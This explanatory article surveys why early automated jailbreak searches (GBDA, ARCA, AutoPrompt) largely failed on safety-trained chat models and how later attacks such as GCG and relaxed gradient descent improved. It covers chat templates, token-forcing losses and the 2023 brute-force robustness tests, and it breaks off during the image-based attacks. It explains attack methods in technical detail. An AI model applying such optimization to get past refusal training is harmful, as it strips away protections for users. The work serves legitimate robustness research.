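# Why early automated jailbreak attacks on aligned language models failed, and what later attacks changed

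## What a jailbreak is and what an automated attack needs

Developers train aligned language models to be helpful and to refuse requests that could cause harm. A jailbreak is an input that gets such a chat model to answer a request it was trained to refuse. People have written jailbreaks by hand since the early days of ChatGPT. In an automated attack, a program tries many inputs, measures how the model responds to each, and keeps the ones that bring it closer to answering.

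In the first half of 2023, automated attacks on text mostly failed. That June, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) tested two of the best in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* They found that the attacks rarely worked on a safety-trained model, and conjectured that a stronger attack might. Within weeks, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a new way of searching over text, confirmed the conjecture. Since then, the question has been which attacks work, on which models, and how much effort they take.

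### How a chat model reads a conversation

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. After "The capital of France is", for example, "Paris" gets nearly all the probability. Software picks one token, adds it to the end of the sequence, and runs the model again. Language models generate all their text this way, including refusals.

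Chat models also treat a conversation as one sequence of tokens to continue, according to Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, part of the documentation for its software library for running open models. Developers pre-train a base model on a huge body of text, then fine-tune it (train it further) on text laid out as messages, with control tokens marking where each message starts and ends and whose it is. The chat template converts a list of messages into that single sequence.

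A typical template puts one marker before the user's message to open the user's turn, another after it to close the turn, and a third to open the assistant's turn. The model continues from that last marker, so it writes a reply. If the software leaves the last marker out, the model may continue the user's message instead. Formats vary, even between models fine-tuned from the same base. Some have no separate marker to open the assistant's turn, so the token that closes the user's message comes last.

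This layout limits an attacker. Carlini and colleagues write the model's full input as three pieces joined end to end:

P_pre ‖ X ‖ P_post

The attacker chooses only X, the user's message. P_pre holds whatever came earlier in the conversation, and P_post holds the fixed tokens that the template adds. So there is always something between the attacker's last token and the model's first one, and the attacker has to influence the answer across that gap. (Someone who runs an open model on their own computer can write anything anywhere in the sequence. The restriction describes a person who uses a chat service.)

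### How training produces refusals

A base model is a poor assistant. Its training text contains few examples of an instruction followed by a good answer, and the model reproduces the profanity and prejudice of the internet. Developers correct this in two main ways. In instruction tuning, they train the model further on tasks with written instructions. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge the model's answers, and developers train the model to produce more of what those people preferred. If the judges consistently prefer polite refusals to helpful answers when requests are dangerous, a refusal becomes the likely continuation of such requests.

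NIST (2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes both methods as ways to curb harmful output, and warns that attackers can later target them to get the harmful capabilities back. This is possible because the training changes how likely the model is to give each response, but does not reliably delete what it learned before and cannot cover every input. A model can refuse in nearly every conversation that its developers thought to test and still be likely to comply after some other input. A jailbreak is such an input. Much of the confusion in 2023 came from the difficulty of telling whether a failed automated search meant that no jailbreak existed or only that the program had not found one.

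### The precedent of images

Researchers had good reason to think that programs would find them easily, because programs had done exactly this to image classifiers for a decade.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues showed in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) that a barely perceptible change to a picture could make a network misclassify it. They found the change by maximizing the network's error, and the same change could fool a second network trained on different pictures. Inputs like this are called adversarial examples.

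Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, reduced the recipe to one step. To train a classifier, developers compute the gradient of its error with respect to its weights, which shows how to adjust each weight so that the error falls. An attacker leaves the weights alone and computes the gradient with respect to the pixels. This shows, for each pixel, whether making it slightly brighter or slightly darker would raise the error. The attacker then moves every pixel by the same small amount in the damaging direction:

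η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the image, y its correct label, θ the weights, J the error, ε the size of the step, and η the change to add to the image.

Goodfellow and his co-authors explain that such small changes matter because networks behave largely like weighted sums, so many tiny changes can add up. The gradient gives the direction to move each pixel value so that every change pushes the sum the same way. If an image has n pixel values and the weights have an average size of m, moving every value by ε in that direction changes the sum by ε·m·n. With 150,000 pixel values, an average weight size of 0.01 and an ε of 0.007, the sum changes by 10.5.

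In the best-known demonstration, a small change to an image of a panda made the classifier label it a gibbon. On handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues used a much larger step and got error rates of 99.9% on a simple classifier and 89.4% on a stronger one. People can see a change of that size but can still read the digits easily. Later attackers mostly use projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps and after each one pulls the image back within the permitted distance of the original.

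Defenses did badly against this. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine that a leading machine learning conference had accepted that year. Seven of them made the gradient useless to an attacker but left the weakness in place, and attacks designed to work around this broke six completely and one partially. Adversarial training, in which developers train the classifier on attacked images, did better. With one such defense, the classifier still got 47% of attacked images right, and the attacks did not contradict the designers' claims. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) got past thirteen more defenses, whose designers had already tried to test them with tailored attacks.

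Tramèr and colleagues found that no single strategy would have beaten all thirteen defenses, and concluded that nobody can automate tailoring attacks to defenses. In image work, a person studied the defense and decided what to optimize, then used gradient descent, which took little compute, to find inputs that broke it. According to *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), this combination broke defenses far more effectively than any human could have unaided, which is unusual in computer security, where human ingenuity normally finds the best attacks.

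The image problem also persists. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, ran ordinary PGD on publicly available image models and gave the resulting pictures to commercial systems, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.2. In hundreds of attempts across six models, the success rate ranged from 22% to 100%, depending on the model and the task. The models answered honestly about pictures they had misperceived, so these attacks were not jailbreaks and refusal training did not affect the outcome.

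### Why researchers expected text to go the same way

A language model is a neural network too, so anyone who has its weights can compute how the probability of a given answer depends on the input. By 2023 researchers had already built adversarial examples for systems that answer questions, classify documents or detect sentiment. Carlini and colleagues claimed that for any trained network and any behavior an attacker picks, it is almost always possible to construct an input that causes that behavior. They also had a scientific motive, because the many stories about clever jailbreaks were hard to study systematically. A program that reliably found the worst input would have let researchers measure how badly a model could behave.

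Researchers attacked language models as if they were image classifiers, with disappointing results. According to Nasr and colleagues, automated text attacks are slow and expensive, need a lot of tuning, and routinely do worse than expert humans. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, attribute the difference to two things that image attackers had and text attackers lack. The first is a clear objective. An attacker can easily write a formula for raising a classifier's error, but not for "produce something harmful". The second is an input that the attacker can adjust by small amounts in the direction of the gradient. An attacker can make a pixel one percent brighter, but can't move a token one percent of the way from "cat" to "dog", because no such token exists.

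That explains why the analogy with images was weaker than it looked. It does not show that aligned models are robust, because attacks can also fail repeatedly when the search is weak.

### Hand-written and automated, jailbreak and injection

Hand-written jailbreaks are usually a kind of social engineering. They give the model a role to play or a pretext for the request, and they read like ordinary language. NIST distinguishes these from two families of automated attacks. Optimization-based attacks define a numerical objective and search for input that improves it. The result is often gibberish because the objective doesn't reward readable text. Model-based attacks use a second language model, the attacker model, to write and revise prompts for the target model, while a judge rates the results. These prompts can be fluent, so a readable jailbreak may not have been written by a person.

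Jailbreaks also differ from prompt injections, although the techniques overlap. In a jailbreak the user is the attacker and works against the intentions of the model's developer, whereas in a prompt injection the user is usually the victim. For example, a stranger might send an email with hidden instructions to someone whose assistant reads their messages, and the assistant might follow them and forward private files. The terms are not entirely settled. NIST calls the email case "indirect" prompt injection and also defines a "direct" kind, which comes from the user and overlaps with jailbreaking. Nasr and colleagues use "prompt injection" only for attacks by an outsider against a user, which is simpler.

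### What the attacker can see

The methods available to an attacker depend on how much the attacker knows about the target. Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels. With white-box access, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute any gradient, as with open-weight models, which anyone can download. The other two levels are black-box, so the attacker can only send inputs and see what comes back. They differ in whether the service returns the probabilities of possible tokens or only the finished text, which matters a great deal to the attacker.

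As a harmless example, suppose someone wants a model to answer "blue" when asked for a color, but it keeps answering "green". A white-box attacker can calculate which changes to the prompt are likely to favor "blue". A black-box attacker who gets probabilities can try a change and see "blue" go from 2% to 3%. This is slow, but it shows that the change helped. An attacker who gets only text sees "green" both times and learns almost nothing.

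White-box attacks are worth running even though most commercial models offer only black-box access. An attacker can build an attack on an open model and then try it on a closed one, as Zhang's group did with images. White-box attacks are also a more demanding test. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that robustness against white-box attackers implies robustness against black-box ones, but the reverse does not hold.

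### The parts of an automated attack

Nasr and colleagues describe most automated attacks as a loop that proposes candidate inputs, scores them, selects the promising ones, updates the search, and repeats. An attacker has to supply four things to build this loop. To illustrate them with a toy example, suppose a program has to make a model answer "What is the weather like in Oslo in May?" with a reply about pineapples.

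- **A goal.** "A reply about pineapples" is too vague for a program to optimize, so the attacker substitutes something precise, for example that the first word of the reply should be "Pineapples".
- **A search.** The program may add ten tokens after the question, and needs some method for choosing which tokens to try. Trying every combination is hopeless.
- **Feedback.** After each try the program needs a sign of whether it is getting warmer. With enough access this can be the probability of "Pineapples" as the first word.
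- **A judge.** Someone or something has to read the final reply and decide whether it counts. The judge can be a person, a rule that looks for certain words, or another language model.

From the judge's verdicts comes the number that nearly every paper in this field reports, the attack success rate (ASR). In its simplest form a researcher takes n test requests, gets one final answer to each, and lets the judge mark every answer 1 for success or 0 for failure:

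ASR = (number of answers marked 1) / n

If 50 of 200 requests end in success, the attack success rate (ASR) is 25%. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the name is misleading, because the figure normally gives the share of requests on which the attacker eventually succeeded, not the share of attacks that worked. A program may try a thousand endings for a single request before one succeeds, and that request still counts once. An ASR of 25% on its own therefore doesn't show how many attempts the attacker needed.

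Each of the four parts can fail on its own. In the pineapple example, the search might raise the probability of the chosen first word from one in a million to one in a thousand, but the model would still talk about the weather. Or the model might begin with "Pineapples" and go on to explain that they have nothing to do with Oslo, which a judge that only looks for the word would wrongly count as a success.

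## Why searching over text is hard

For feedback, most white-box attacks use the token-forcing loss, which is the negative log probability of a chosen output. The attacker fixes a target, a string of tokens t₁, t₂, …, and looks for the suffix x that minimizes

L(x) = −Σᵢ log p(tᵢ | prompt, x, t₁ … tᵢ₋₁)

The sum runs over the tokens of the target, and "prompt" stands for everything else in the model's input, including the chat template. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced GCG and used this loss. *Claudini* (2026), a study in which AI agents designed new attack algorithms, uses the same formula.

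Suppose the target is two tokens, "Pineapples" and "are". If the model gives "Pineapples" a probability of 1% and then gives "are" 50%, the whole target has a probability of 0.5% and the loss is about 5.3. A new suffix that doubles the first probability lowers the loss to 4.6. Computing the loss takes only one run of the model (a forward pass), because the attacker already knows the target, so the program can append it to the input and read off the probability of every target token at once.

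The loss also has a natural stopping point. Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization* that if the whole target has a probability above one half, each of its tokens must too. A model that always picks the most likely token will then write out the target. In practice, the model often does so at much lower probabilities.

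Choosing x is the hard part because every position in the suffix has to hold a real token. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and 20 positions, there are about 10⁹⁰ possible suffixes. An attacker could start with one suffix and improve it one token at a time, but each step would still have 20 × 32,000 = 640,000 possible single-token changes, too many to test. Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent*, timed GCG on a 7-billion-parameter model with one data-center GPU. It scored 256 candidates per step and ran at 0.3 steps a second. At that pace, testing all 640,000 changes would take more than two hours, and a run of 1,000 steps would take about three months.

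So attackers need a shortcut, and the obvious one is the gradient. A model first looks up an embedding for each token, a long list of numbers, and then applies only smooth arithmetic, so the loss has a gradient with respect to the embeddings. But only 32,000 points in the embedding space correspond to tokens, and a slight move from one of them lands on a point that no text can produce.

By 2023, researchers had tried two ways to search over discrete tokens. Continuous relaxation lets the search move through points between tokens and converts the result to real tokens at the end. Token swapping stays on real tokens throughout and uses the gradient only to guess which replacement would help.

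### Optimizing a mixture and rounding it

The best-known early relaxation is GBDA, short for Gradient-based Distributional Attack, which Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, built to fool text classifiers. It works as follows:

1. For each position, the program keeps a score for every token in the vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities.
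2. It adds random noise and turns the result into a set of weights that sum to one, usually with most of the weight on a few tokens. A setting called the temperature controls how close this comes to a single token.
3. It averages the embeddings of all the tokens using these weights, and feeds the average to the model as if it were a token.
4. It computes the loss and its gradient, adjusts the scores, and repeats.
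5. At the end it draws real tokens from the final probabilities.

Guo and colleagues acknowledge that some of the texts they draw in the last step don't fool the model even when the optimizer has lowered the loss, so they draw several and test each one.

As a toy example, suppose that an embedding is a single number x, that the loss is x² − x, and that the vocabulary has only two tokens, at −1 and at 2. Both tokens have a loss of 2. An even mixture of the two sits at 0.5, where the loss reaches its minimum of −0.25. (A real token-forcing loss never goes below zero, but only the differences matter here.) Gradient descent on mixtures leads to this point, but no text corresponds to it. The attacker has to send one token or the other, and either choice puts the loss back at 2.

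Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, give reason to doubt that the nearest text is usually good enough, even in real embeddings with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. They trained continuous prompts, made of free vectors instead of tokens, to get GPT-2 to do five classification tasks, and penalized each prompt for straying from the embeddings of some irrelevant text, such as the instructions for a different task. Across 62 irrelevant texts, the average loss of accuracy ranged from 0.6% to 2.3%, depending on the task, and the prompts still rounded to the irrelevant text almost word for word. One sentence can therefore be the nearest text to good prompts for five different tasks, though it is very unlikely to be a good prompt for all of them. The effect was stronger in larger models.

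Rounding after every step, instead of once at the end, can keep the search from moving at all. If the nearest other token is at a distance of 1 and each gradient step covers 0.2, the program rounds back to where it started every time. *Hard Prompts Made Easy* (Wen, Jain and colleagues, 2023) introduced PEZ, a method designed to avoid this. PEZ keeps a continuous prompt in the background. At each step it rounds a copy to the nearest real tokens, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the unrounded prompt. Every gradient therefore comes from real text, and small steps still add up. After three steps of 0.2, the background prompt has moved 0.6, more than halfway to the new token, so the rounded copy switches to it.

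Both methods worked well on the tasks they were designed for. GBDA cut a news classifier's accuracy from 95.1% to 2.5% while roughly preserving the meaning of the articles. Wen's group used PEZ to find short text prompts that make an image generator reproduce a given picture, and eight tokens did nearly as well as a tool that used up to 77. They also used it to find prompts for sorting film reviews into positive and negative. GPT-2 got about 88% right with a PEZ prompt, compared with 81% without one. It got 93% with a continuous prompt that never had to become text, which suggests that requiring real tokens lowers accuracy by about five percentage points on an easy task.

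Forcing a language model to produce a chosen output is harder than fooling a classifier. Jones and colleagues note that their search covers far more possible inputs than a typical attack on a classifier, and that far fewer outputs count as a success. When they used GBDA to try to make GPT-2 produce specific three-token phrases, it succeeded less than 1% of the time.

### Swapping one token at a time

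Token swapping goes back to Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*. Their program attacked classifiers that read text letter by letter, and it looked for the single letter whose replacement would do the most damage. Testing every replacement takes a forward pass each. HotFlip instead estimates all of them from one forward pass and one gradient computation. For an attacker who wants to lower a loss L by replacing an old token with a new one, the estimate is

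change in L ≈ ∇L · (e_new − e_old)

Here e_old and e_new are the two embeddings and ∇L is the gradient at the old one. The formula treats the slope at the current token as constant all the way to the new one. HotFlip then uses beam search, which keeps several partly changed texts at once, to find changes that work well together.

This attack fooled a four-topic news classifier more than 90% of the time, even when Ebrahimi and colleagues counted only mistakes made with at least 90% confidence. When they required only 50% confidence, the attack needed to change about 4% of the characters on average. It did much worse when it changed whole words. Under strict rules to preserve the meaning of film reviews, changing one or two words fooled a classifier on only 2% of the reviews it had classified correctly.

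Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, dropped the requirement to preserve the text and looked for short strings that would work on any input. In one test, a model judged whether one sentence followed from another. Where the answer was yes, it was right about 90% of the time, but this fell to less than 1% when the researchers put the word "nobody" in front of the second sentence. They also found six tokens that made the smallest GPT-2, which had no safety training, produce explicitly racist statements in 63% of samples. They tried gradient steps followed by rounding, but chose swapping tokens because it converged faster.

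### When the gradient points to the wrong token

The weakness of swapping is that it assumes the slope stays the same. Suppose the loss is again x² − x, but the current token is at 0 and the two possible replacements are at 0.5 and 3. The slope at 0 is −1, so the estimates for the replacements are −0.5 and −3.

| Replacement token | Change the slope predicts | True change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| at 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.25 |
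| at 3 | −3 | +6 |

Ranking the tokens by slope puts the token at 3 first, although it makes things much worse. The token at 0.5, the only one that helps, comes second. The slope at 0 is correct and points in the right direction, but it doesn't show that the curve turns upward at 0.5.

This happens in real attacks. *GlitchMiner* (2024), which uses similar methods to find tokens that make models malfunction, attributes the errors in these estimates to the approximation being accurate near the current token and poor far from it. *TAO-Attack* (2026) makes a related criticism of GCG. In a space with many dimensions, GCG's formula can give a replacement a good score because it lies in the right direction or just because it is far away, so a long jump in a mediocre direction can outrank a short one in a good direction.

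The simplest fix is to use the gradient to shortlist candidates, then compute the true loss of each. In the example, a program that does this with the top two candidates will pick the token at 0.5. *AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) uses this method. It chooses one position, uses the gradient to pick the k most promising replacements there, runs the model once for each, and keeps the best. GCG later used the same two steps but drew its candidates from every position in the suffix.

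Shin and colleagues generated prompts automatically to measure what a language model knows, not to attack it. Hand-written questions may underestimate that knowledge if they are badly worded. The automatic prompts drew correct answers to 43.3% of factual questions, compared with 34.1% for the best earlier single prompts. On film reviews, RoBERTa reached 91% accuracy with an automatic prompt and 85% with a hand-written one.

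The search can work even with an inaccurate gradient, because it uses the true loss to make the final choice among candidates. For example, *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) replaces the gradient in GCG with a program's prediction of it.

But scoring can only correct the order of candidates on the shortlist. AutoPrompt's shortlists for film reviews had 10 or 100 tokens, out of a vocabulary of tens of thousands. If enough distant tokens look better than they are, they fill the shortlist and the search never tests the useful one.

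Jones and colleagues tried to improve the list itself. Their algorithm, ARCA (Autoregressive Randomized Coordinate Ascent), averages the gradients at several randomly chosen tokens, so the ranking depends less on the slope at a single point. In the toy example, the slopes at 0, 0.5 and 3 are −1, 0 and 5, which average about 1.3. This average ranks the token at 0.5 above the one at 3. It wrongly ranks staying at 0 first, but exact scoring of the top two then picks the token at 0.5.

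Jones and colleagues tested this on 992 short comments that people had rated as toxic, looking for prompts that would make GPT-2 produce each one. For three-token comments, ARCA succeeded 58% of the time, AutoPrompt 29% and GBDA 4%. These figures exclude comments that no method produced in any run, since some may be impossible to produce. Counting all the comments, every method failed more often than it succeeded. Because the output was fixed in this test, they could attribute ARCA's whole lead over AutoPrompt to the averaging, which gave a better guess about which tokens to test.

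Before they were tried on chat models, the early methods had worked well on easier problems. None of the systems they had attacked was a chat model that had learned to refuse. An attack on a four-label classifier succeeds if it produces any of the three wrong labels. Wallace and colleagues found that some of their triggers exploited quirks in the training data, where "nobody", for example, was the word most strongly associated with contradictions. In ARCA's tests, the attacker wrote the tokens directly before the output, where a chat template would normally put its own.

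### How much discreteness explains

When Carlini and colleagues attacked chat models in 2023, they had no single exact output to aim for, so they aimed for a few chosen tokens. They still called the discreteness of text a fundamental challenge. They easily attacked chat models through images, where the input is continuous, so discreteness may explain why the text attacks failed.

The discreteness of text only partly explains why early attacks failed, because later attacks faced the same discrete inputs and did far better. AutoPrompt and GCG are nearly the same algorithm, but in the test by Zou and colleagues, AutoPrompt made the model produce the exact target text 25% of the time and GCG did so 88% of the time.

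Swapping methods always work with real tokens, so they left open whether ordinary gradient descent could work on discrete text. Geisler and colleagues tested this by applying projected gradient descent, the standard attack on images, to mixtures of tokens. As in GBDA, each position holds a set of weights over the vocabulary. After each gradient step, the program makes two corrections. It first moves the weights to the nearest set that has no negative values and sums to one, which tends to set most of them to exactly zero. Then it limits how evenly the remaining weight can spread, which pushes each position toward a single token. In one run, these corrections cut the number of tokens with nonzero weight at each position from about 65,000 to 10.

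The program also rounds the mixture at every step, computes the true loss of the resulting text, and saves the best text so far. The search can therefore succeed if any step produces a good text, even if the final mixture rounds badly.

Geisler and colleagues gave each attack 60 seconds per prompt on Vicuna, an open chat model. Their version of gradient descent succeeded on 87% of prompts, GCG on 83% and GBDA on 40%. The difference between gradient descent and GCG is too small to mean much with 100 prompts, and the times for gradient descent are averages from running 25 prompts in parallel. The difference between gradient descent and GBDA is more informative because both methods optimize mixtures and take just under 30 steps a second, and the researchers tried 128 settings for each. Changing how the program handles mixtures more than doubled the success rate.

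It is less clear which change caused the improvement. The paper's summary emphasizes careful control of the error from relaxation, which suggests that the limit on spreading was responsible. But when Geisler and colleagues removed that limit, the average loss rose only from 0.078 to 0.085, which is within the margin of error. Fixing the suffix length as well raised it to 0.092. They conclude that most of the improvement over GBDA came from the choice of relaxation, which can give tokens a weight of exactly zero. That choice also reduces the rounding error, since a mixture of ten tokens is closer to real text than a mixture of thousands. The general explanation may therefore still be right, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of rounding error.

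They also report that the program sometimes takes many steps to find a better text, and that real prompts seem much harder to find than relaxed ones. Relaxation hasn't overtaken swapping since then. When *Claudini* compared 33 existing methods, including GBDA and projected gradient descent, the strongest was a descendant of GCG that swaps tokens.

The same study offers good evidence that the quality of the search still matters. Its agents developed their algorithms on a task that involves no refusals: finding 15 tokens that make a model output 10 randomly chosen ones. An easy solution should exist, since the 15 tokens can ask the model to repeat the other 10. Yet the best of the older methods, after extensive automatic tuning, got stuck at a loss of 1.41. Algorithms that Claude Opus 4.6 designed, mostly by recombining parts of existing ones, reached a loss about ten times lower, even though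 they also had to search over discrete text.

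## The 2023 test of whether models were robust or attacks were weak

In June 2023, Carlini and colleagues ran two text attacks, ARCA and GBDA, against three language models. ARCA swaps tokens, while GBDA optimizes mixtures of them. The researchers skipped older methods such as HotFlip because ARCA generalizes and outperforms them.

The researchers chose toxic language as the misbehavior to test for because a program could recognize it. For each test, they picked one to three tokens of rude or abusive text from comments that Jones and colleagues had collected. An attack succeeded if the model's answer contained that text anywhere. The models picked the most likely next token at each step, so the same input always gave the same answer.

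Each test began with a harmless conversation from Open Assistant, a public collection of sample chats, cut off after some number of rounds. The attacker could add up to 30 tokens to the user's message, before or after the question. The attacker could not change the fixed tokens that followed the message and opened the assistant's turn.

Carlini and colleagues used the token-forcing loss during the search, with the toxic text at the start of the answer. Checking whole answers would have been slow, because the program would have had to generate each answer token by token and trace the gradient back through every step. They acknowledge that targeting the start of the answer may make the attack somewhat harder. It might be easier to steer a model toward a rude word over several sentences than to make it start with one.

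The three models differed in their training. GPT-2 is a plain language model with no chat or safety training. The version of LLaMA in the test could chat, but its developers had made no explicit attempt to align it. Vicuna is a relative of LLaMA whose fine-tuning was meant to prevent toxic answers, among other things. (The paper's appendix links the name to StableVicuna, a variant trained with RLHF.)

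| Model | ARCA, tokens before the question | ARCA, tokens after | GBDA, tokens before | GBDA, tokens after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 | 67% | 84% | 12% | 16% |
| LLaMA | 2% | 61% | 1% | 10% |
| Vicuna | 6% | 8% | 0% | 1% |

When the attack tokens came after the question, ARCA succeeded 61% of the time on LLaMA and 8% on Vicuna. Safety training is the obvious possible explanation for that difference, or part of it, though the two models may also differ in other ways.

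The results for tokens placed before the question don't fit this explanation. ARCA did no better on LLaMA than on Vicuna in that position, although LLaMA had no safety training. Something other than alignment must have stopped the attack on LLaMA, and the same thing may have stopped it on Vicuna.

If anything, the simple word check overstated how well the attacks worked. Carlini and colleagues read some of the answers and found fewer than ten in which the model produced the toxic text and then took it back, for example by adding that it was joking.

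### Losing the last tokens before the answer

ARCA had done much better in its original tests. Jones and colleagues gave it between two and eight tokens, placed directly before the output. When the target was the name of a US senator, ARCA found a prompt that made GPT-2 produce it 72% of the time on average. (GBDA never got above 5%.)

An attacker who controls the last tokens before the model's output has a big advantage. If the target is "pineapple", the attacker can end the input with "The spiky tropical fruit with a crown of leaves is the", and a language model will very likely continue with the right word. In a chat, the template closes the user's turn after "the" and opens the assistant's, so the model has to start a reply, which usually begins with something like "You're thinking of". The attacker's text still affects what comes next, but it has to outweigh the template tokens that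 follow it, which all favor an ordinary opening.

Tokens placed before the question are at a further disadvantage because the question also comes between them and the answer. A chat model has learned to respond to the question it has just read. This probably explains why their position made so much difference on LLaMA and so little on GPT-2, which has no chat training.

Carlini and colleagues say the poor results on chat models are unsurprising, since ARCA had made GPT-2 produce toxic text less than 40% of the time even when it controlled every token before the output. Their own GPT-2 success rates, 67% and 84%, are well above that even though the attack did not control the last tokens, most likely because ARCA now had 30 tokens to work with instead of eight at most. So an attack can succeed without controlling the last tokens, and losing that control seems to matter most on models that have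 learned to take turns.

The original setting is realistic for a code-completion tool but not for a chat service. A code-completion tool continues whatever the programmer has typed, so the user writes the last tokens.

### Telling a robust model from a weak attack

Vicuna's low attack success rates could mean either that the model was robust, with few or no 30-token inputs that would have worked, or that working inputs existed and ARCA and GBDA failed to find them. Running the same attacks on more requests can't show which is right, because both explanations predict more failures.

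Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, had developed a test for the same problem with images. They give the attack a task that is known to have a solution and check whether it finds one. To build the task, they make many slightly altered copies of an image. Most copies stay well within the distance that the attacker may move the image, and at least one lies at the limit. They then replace only the last layer of the defended classifier, training the new layer to separate the copies at the limit from the others. If the new layer separates them perfectly, each copy at the limit is an adversarial example the attacker may use, and any competent attack should find that example or a similar one.

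Zimmermann and colleagues applied this test to thirteen published defenses, using the attacks each defense's designers had relied on. Eleven of the evaluations failed because the attack succeeded on clearly less than 95% of the solvable problems. In one case the attack succeeded on 4%, and they found a bug in its code. After they fixed the bug and allowed more steps, the attack solved every test problem. They then ran it on the real defense, whose accuracy on attacked images fell from the published 60% to 1% or less.

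They compare a failed test to an error on line 9 of a proof. The error invalidates the proof, but the theorem may still be true. Similarly, a defense may be sound even if its designers tested it with a weak attack.

The test can mislead in other ways. Two flawed evaluations passed it. In one of them, the attack itself worked, but the designers had run it with the wrong labels, so it sometimes corrected the classifier's mistakes. Four of the stronger attacks that later broke these defenses also failed the test.

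*Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) proposed a version of the test that uses brute force to look for existing adversarial examples instead of planting them. Nobody can search all the images near a given one, so the test tries points on a grid in a slice of the space with one to six dimensions, then runs projected gradient descent (PGD) in the same slice. On an undefended classifier, a single run of PGD found 92% of the images known to be vulnerable, and ten runs found all of them. On a classifier with a defense called k-Winners-Take-All, a single run found 63% and the grid found 95%. The defense had only made the adversarial examples harder to find with gradients.

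### Finding rare outputs by brute force

Carlini and colleagues followed this second approach, because short texts are easy to enumerate. They started from the model's outputs instead of choosing a toxic word, since even brute force might never find a text that produces a particular word. They built each test case like this:

1. Take a piece of text from Wikipedia, such as "Barack".
2. Put every possible sequence of N tokens in front of it, or a million random ones if there are too many, and record what GPT-2 produces next each time.
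3. Keep the piece of text if the output is almost always the same, but not quite always. After "Barack", GPT-2 nearly always produces "Obama". But if the words in front are "The first name [", it will probably close the bracket.
4. Make the rarest output the target.

The attack then has to find tokens to put in front of the same text so that GPT-2 produces the target. Any sequence that works counts, even if it differs from the one brute force found. As in a chat, fixed text sits between the attacker's tokens and the output.

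The researchers set the difficulty so that about one sequence in a million works, which still leaves many solutions. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so there are 2.5 billion two-token sequences, of which about 2,500 would work. For longer sequences, the number of solutions is astronomical.

The researchers made eight sets of test cases, with 2, 5, 10 or 20 tokens for the attacker and targets of different lengths, and averaged the results. Because the pass rates were low, they also gave the attacks two, five and ten times as many tokens as brute force had needed.

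| Tokens the attack could use | ARCA | GBDA | Brute force |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As many as brute force | 11.1% | 3.1% | 100% |
| Twice as many | 14.6% | 6.2% | 100% |
| Five times as many | 25.8% | 8.8% | 100% |
| Ten times as many | 30.6% | 9.5% | 100% |

Brute force scores 100% by construction, since the test set contains only cases it solved. Every case therefore has a solution, and the rest of the table shows the share that each of the other attacks found. Even with ten times the tokens, ARCA missed more than two thirds of them.

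Carlini and colleagues stress that they don't consider the two methods faulty. Both largely succeed at the tasks they were designed for, but controlling an output from a distance is much harder.

### What a failed attack is worth

A rough calculation shows how little ARCA's failures on Vicuna reveal about whether jailbreaks exist. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a jailbreak exists for a given request. If an attack that finds existing jailbreaks 11.1% of the time finds nothing, that probability drops to 47%. If the attack found them 99% of the time, the same failure would lower the probability to 1%.

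This applies ARCA's pass rate on GPT-2 to Vicuna, which is a big assumption. Brute force takes up to a million runs of the model per piece of text, so the researchers built their test cases with GPT-2 only. The targets were also harmless. A closing bracket after "Barack" is unusual, but nobody trained GPT-2 to avoid it. Safety training specifically discourages the outputs that an attacker wants from Vicuna, and might leave far fewer than one working sequence in a million, or none.

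The test may also have been too hard. Zimmermann and colleagues warn that an overly difficult test makes a good attack look bad, and ARCA's results show some sign of this. ARCA made GPT-2 produce toxic text in 67% to 84% of attempts, but passed at most 31% of the test cases on the same model. Getting toxic text from GPT-2 was evidently easier than getting an output that occurs once in a million sequences. So an attack could fail most of these tests and still work well against a real model. It's unclear whether Vicuna's toxic outputs were easier or harder to reach than the test targets.

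ARCA and GBDA miss most of the solutions that exist on a small, unprotected model, so their failure on an aligned model isn't evidence that the model is robust. However, the experiment doesn't show that a jailbreak for Vicuna existed.

### Attacking through images

To argue that one probably did, Carlini and colleagues attacked three open systems that accept pictures as well as text: MiniGPT-4 (in two versions), LLaVA and LLaMA Adapter. In MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA, a vision network converts the picture into a list of numbers, and another component converts that list into vectors of the same kind as token embeddings. The language model processes these vectors as if they were tokens.

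The probability of the next token is a differentiable function of the image's pixels, so the standard method for attacking image classifiers applies with almost no changes. The program starts from an image of random noise and adjusts the pixels along the gradient until the model produces the target output. The researchers used the same toxic phrases and the same kind of sample conversations as in the text attacks.

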